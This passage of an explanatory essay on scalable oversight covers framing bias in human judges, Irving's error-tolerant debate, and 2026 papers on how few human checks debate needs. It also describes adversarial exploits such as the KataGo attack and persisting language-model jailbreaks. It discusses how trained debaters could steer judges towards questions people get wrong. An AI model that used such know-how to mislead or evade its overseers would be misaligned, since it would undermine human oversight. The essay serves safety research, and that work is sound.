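Expertise in a subject doesn't seem to remove framing effects. I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit; doctors just as prone as patients* (2011) reports on a survey that asked doctors and recently hospitalised patients in Geneva to interpret an imaginary trial in which a new drug raised survival from 94% to 96%. Some read those figures, some read that deaths fell from 6% to 4%, some read that the drug cut deaths by a third, and some read all three. The framing biased doctors and patients to a similar degree.

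Christiano's overseer would have practice at spotting frames, which the doctors lacked. *Training in statistical analysis reduces the framing effect among medical students* tested medical students and trainee doctors in Argentina before and after lessons on probability and sampling. Several framing effects weakened in one group or the other, by modest to significant amounts. The participants answered the questionnaire twice, so familiarity with it may explain some of the improvement.

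Attribute framing, describing the same thing by its good side or its bad side, was one of the effects most resistant to training. The patch that "closes 19" holes or "leaves one" open is an example, so training may be weakest against the kind of wording an attacker could most easily use on the group. Training can also create shared errors. If every copy learns to distrust cheerful descriptions, an attacker can get a good patch rejected by describing it cheerfully.

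### Testing for disagreements

Christiano's proposed search through 10⁸ queries looks for corruption, so it would miss honest mistakes. Developers could adapt it by asking two groups of judges the same question, worded differently for each group, and comparing the answers. With 25 judges per wording, they would usually notice a gap as large as 75% versus 35%, but they would need about 1,500 per wording to reliably notice a gap of five percentage points.

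Nobody needs to know the right answer to run this test. But it doesn't show which wording is misleading, and it misses the error in the bat-and-ball problem, where every version produces the same mistake. Collecting 25 answers to each of 10⁸ queries would also increase the labor from 500 person-years to 12,500. A model that imitates the overseer could answer with far less human labor, but the results would then describe the model rather than the overseer.

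### Errors in unknown places

Geoffrey Irving co-wrote the original debate proposal and is now chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). His *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) considers what a debate could do about human errors when nobody knows where they are.

He imagines a computation that uses people's answers to small questions. It is too large to run in full, so the debate has to let the judge skip most of it. People aren't consistent, so he represents their response to each question as a set of possible answers with probabilities. Asking more people can overcome this randomness. If people are systematically wrong about a question, the computation has to reach its conclusion through other questions.

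Irving then assumes that people are wrong about at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from a probability distribution µ. The errors don't have to be independent, and they can all be in the same direction.

Irving uses this assumption in a debate where Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute her. Bob chooses a rule that marks some questions as unreliable, but it may mark no more than a fraction ε of the questions from µ. Whenever the debate needs the answer to a marked question, Bob can replace people's answer with any other. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that survives errors on that scale.

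Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can mark 100 of them. If Alice's case depends on one answer, Bob marks that question and wins. If it depends on the majority of 300 answers and all 300 support her, Bob can reverse only 100 of them, and she wins. If only 160 support her, he can defeat her by reversing 11. Alice therefore needs an argument that still holds after Bob reverses any 100 answers.

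Bob's rule must cover every possible question, so it is far too large to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. The judge can ask Cliff whether to reject a particular question, and Cliff returns to his saved state after each reply, so his answers stay consistent. Sampling questions from µ shows whether he rejects too many. The weakness is that Cliff must have thought through his whole strategy before the debate begins.

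A more basic problem is how to choose the distribution µ. People may be wrong about only one in 1,000 of the questions they normally receive, but trained debaters could steer towards strange questions that people mostly get wrong. In Christiano's terms, this takes only about ten bits of selection. Developers could instead define µ as the questions that come up in debates, which they can observe. They would then have to assume that people are nearly always right about those questions, however strange.

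Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε when there is often no correct answer to check people's answers against. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time could sometimes provide better answers, which would give some idea of ε if developers knew µ. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making progress on useful work, then lower it a little. The margin for error would then depend on how much the system could tolerate while still making progress, and Irving admitted that this option "isn't amazing".

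Dai also drew an analogy with a debate about whether one computer program ever stops running. If the judges can answer this question for any program, and µ covers all programs equally, only a tiny fraction of their answers are relevant to this program, so Bob can overrule them all. The same could happen in a debate about one company's backups, since hardly any of the questions people normally answer are about those backups. A narrower µ would limit Bob's power, but developers would then need evidence that people make few mistakes on that subject.

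### How little a judge has to inspect

Several theoretical papers from 2026 examine how much human judgment a debate or similar procedure needs. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits that a judge must inspect. In its main method, Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation, and Bob points to a step that he claims is wrong. The judge reads the number of that step, Alice's result for it, and the two values it depends on. For a computation with about a million steps, the step number takes 20 bits, and the result and the two values take three more. The total of 23 bits is below the 26.6 at which Christiano feels safe.

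The method's saving is close to the best possible. The number of bits it needs grows slowly with the number of steps to check, and would be 63 for 10¹⁸ steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if the right answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge must inspect about 20 bits under any method.

These results assume that both debaters have unlimited ability, so Bob can always find a wrong step, and that the judge never makes a mistake. The verdict depends on one small check, so a single error by the judge can reverse it. The checks are also simple pieces of logic, unlike most questions a person would need to answer about a plan. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave debaters of limited ability and questions about human values as open problems.

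In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice loses if her argument is too sensitive to small errors, so Bob doesn't need to know which step is wrong. In their example, she says that a statistical assumption is justified because two-thirds of the published papers on the subject support it. If most papers don't, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob picks one at random from the two-thirds she counted as support, so he has at least a one-in-four chance of picking one she misreported. If she had claimed the support of only 50 papers out of 99, one false report could have changed the result, and Bob might have had to check all 50 to find it.

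The measure ρ describes how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the smaller claims. Each claim gets a weight, chosen so that any set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. ρ is the smallest possible sum of all the claims' weights under this condition. Bob picks a claim with probability proportional to its weight, so if there are enough errors to overturn the conclusion, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false claim. In the example with two-thirds support, ρ is 4.

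Alice then has to defend the chosen claim by splitting it again. After d rounds, a person sees and judges only the small claim that remains, and the chance of catching a lie is at least 1/ρᵈ. If ρ is 4 and there are five rounds, that minimum is one in 1,024, so Bob would need about 3,070 repetitions, each ending in a human judgment, to have a 95% chance of catching her. Checking every claim would take far more work, since 99 papers at each of five levels make 9.5 billion claims. Li and colleagues prove that no method that can learn about human judgment only by asking questions can do much better than Bob's.

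In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) remove the second debater. A single AI system reports its result, and people check a sample of the answers it relied on. The method works when changing any small fraction ε of the human answers would not affect the result. In the most efficient versions, the number of answers people must check is proportional to 1/ε, however long the computation is.

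Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, reduce the work such checks require by restoring the AI system to a saved state before each question, so that it can't adapt its replies to earlier questions. Meta-execution gets the same benefit by using copies that nobody can alter. In a trial with an image classifier instead of a human judge, Guan and colleagues needed a median of about 76 answers, even for computations that used up to 67 million.

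Chen and colleagues suggest making a computation tolerate wrong answers by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This works for independent mistakes but, as with the 101 judges, not for shared ones. If people have the same bias about 5% of the questions, a majority vote will get nearly all of those wrong, and a computation that tolerates only 1% wrong answers may fail.

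All these methods check an AI system's claims against what people would say, so their guarantees are only as good as people's answers. There is also little evidence about how they work in practice. Li and colleagues set out to improve a debate method that UK AISI lists as still needing an empirical test.

### Weaknesses that come from learning

A model trained to imitate the overseer can fail on inputs that the overseer would handle correctly. Christiano doesn't expect security amplification to remove such flaws, or to overcome any limits on how secure a judge the model can represent.

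*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR.AI, argued that a moderately well-resourced attacker could exploit any machine learning system of the time that did a non-trivial task. It cited KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any person. Researchers trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it beat a superhuman version of the program in 97% of games. Go programs are trained specifically to beat opponents, so they should have been unusually hard to exploit. As of March 2026, people could also still get around the safeguards on language models, though this had become harder, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving* (2026).

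Voting among copies of a model doesn't protect against these weaknesses, because every copy shares them. Randomly rewording the question may help if the model fails only on an exact string of characters, but not if it has misunderstood a whole class of situations. Testing a person on 10⁸ queries doesn't show how a model trained to imitate them will respond, so developers would have to repeat the test on the model. A lookup table of the person's own answers avoids this problem at first, but the problem returns with distillation.

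According to the FAR.AI essay, amplification has some advantage because a copy that asks other copies for help has a reason to avoid questions that might make them fail, whereas a system that trains against a judge does not. But the copies also know a lot about their own weaknesses, and corruption could still spread between them. The essay rated the risk of exploitation as medium for amplification and high for debate. It gave only a 20% chance that researchers would make AI systems robust to such attacks before AI transformed the world, and recommended work on safety methods that tolerate exploitable parts.
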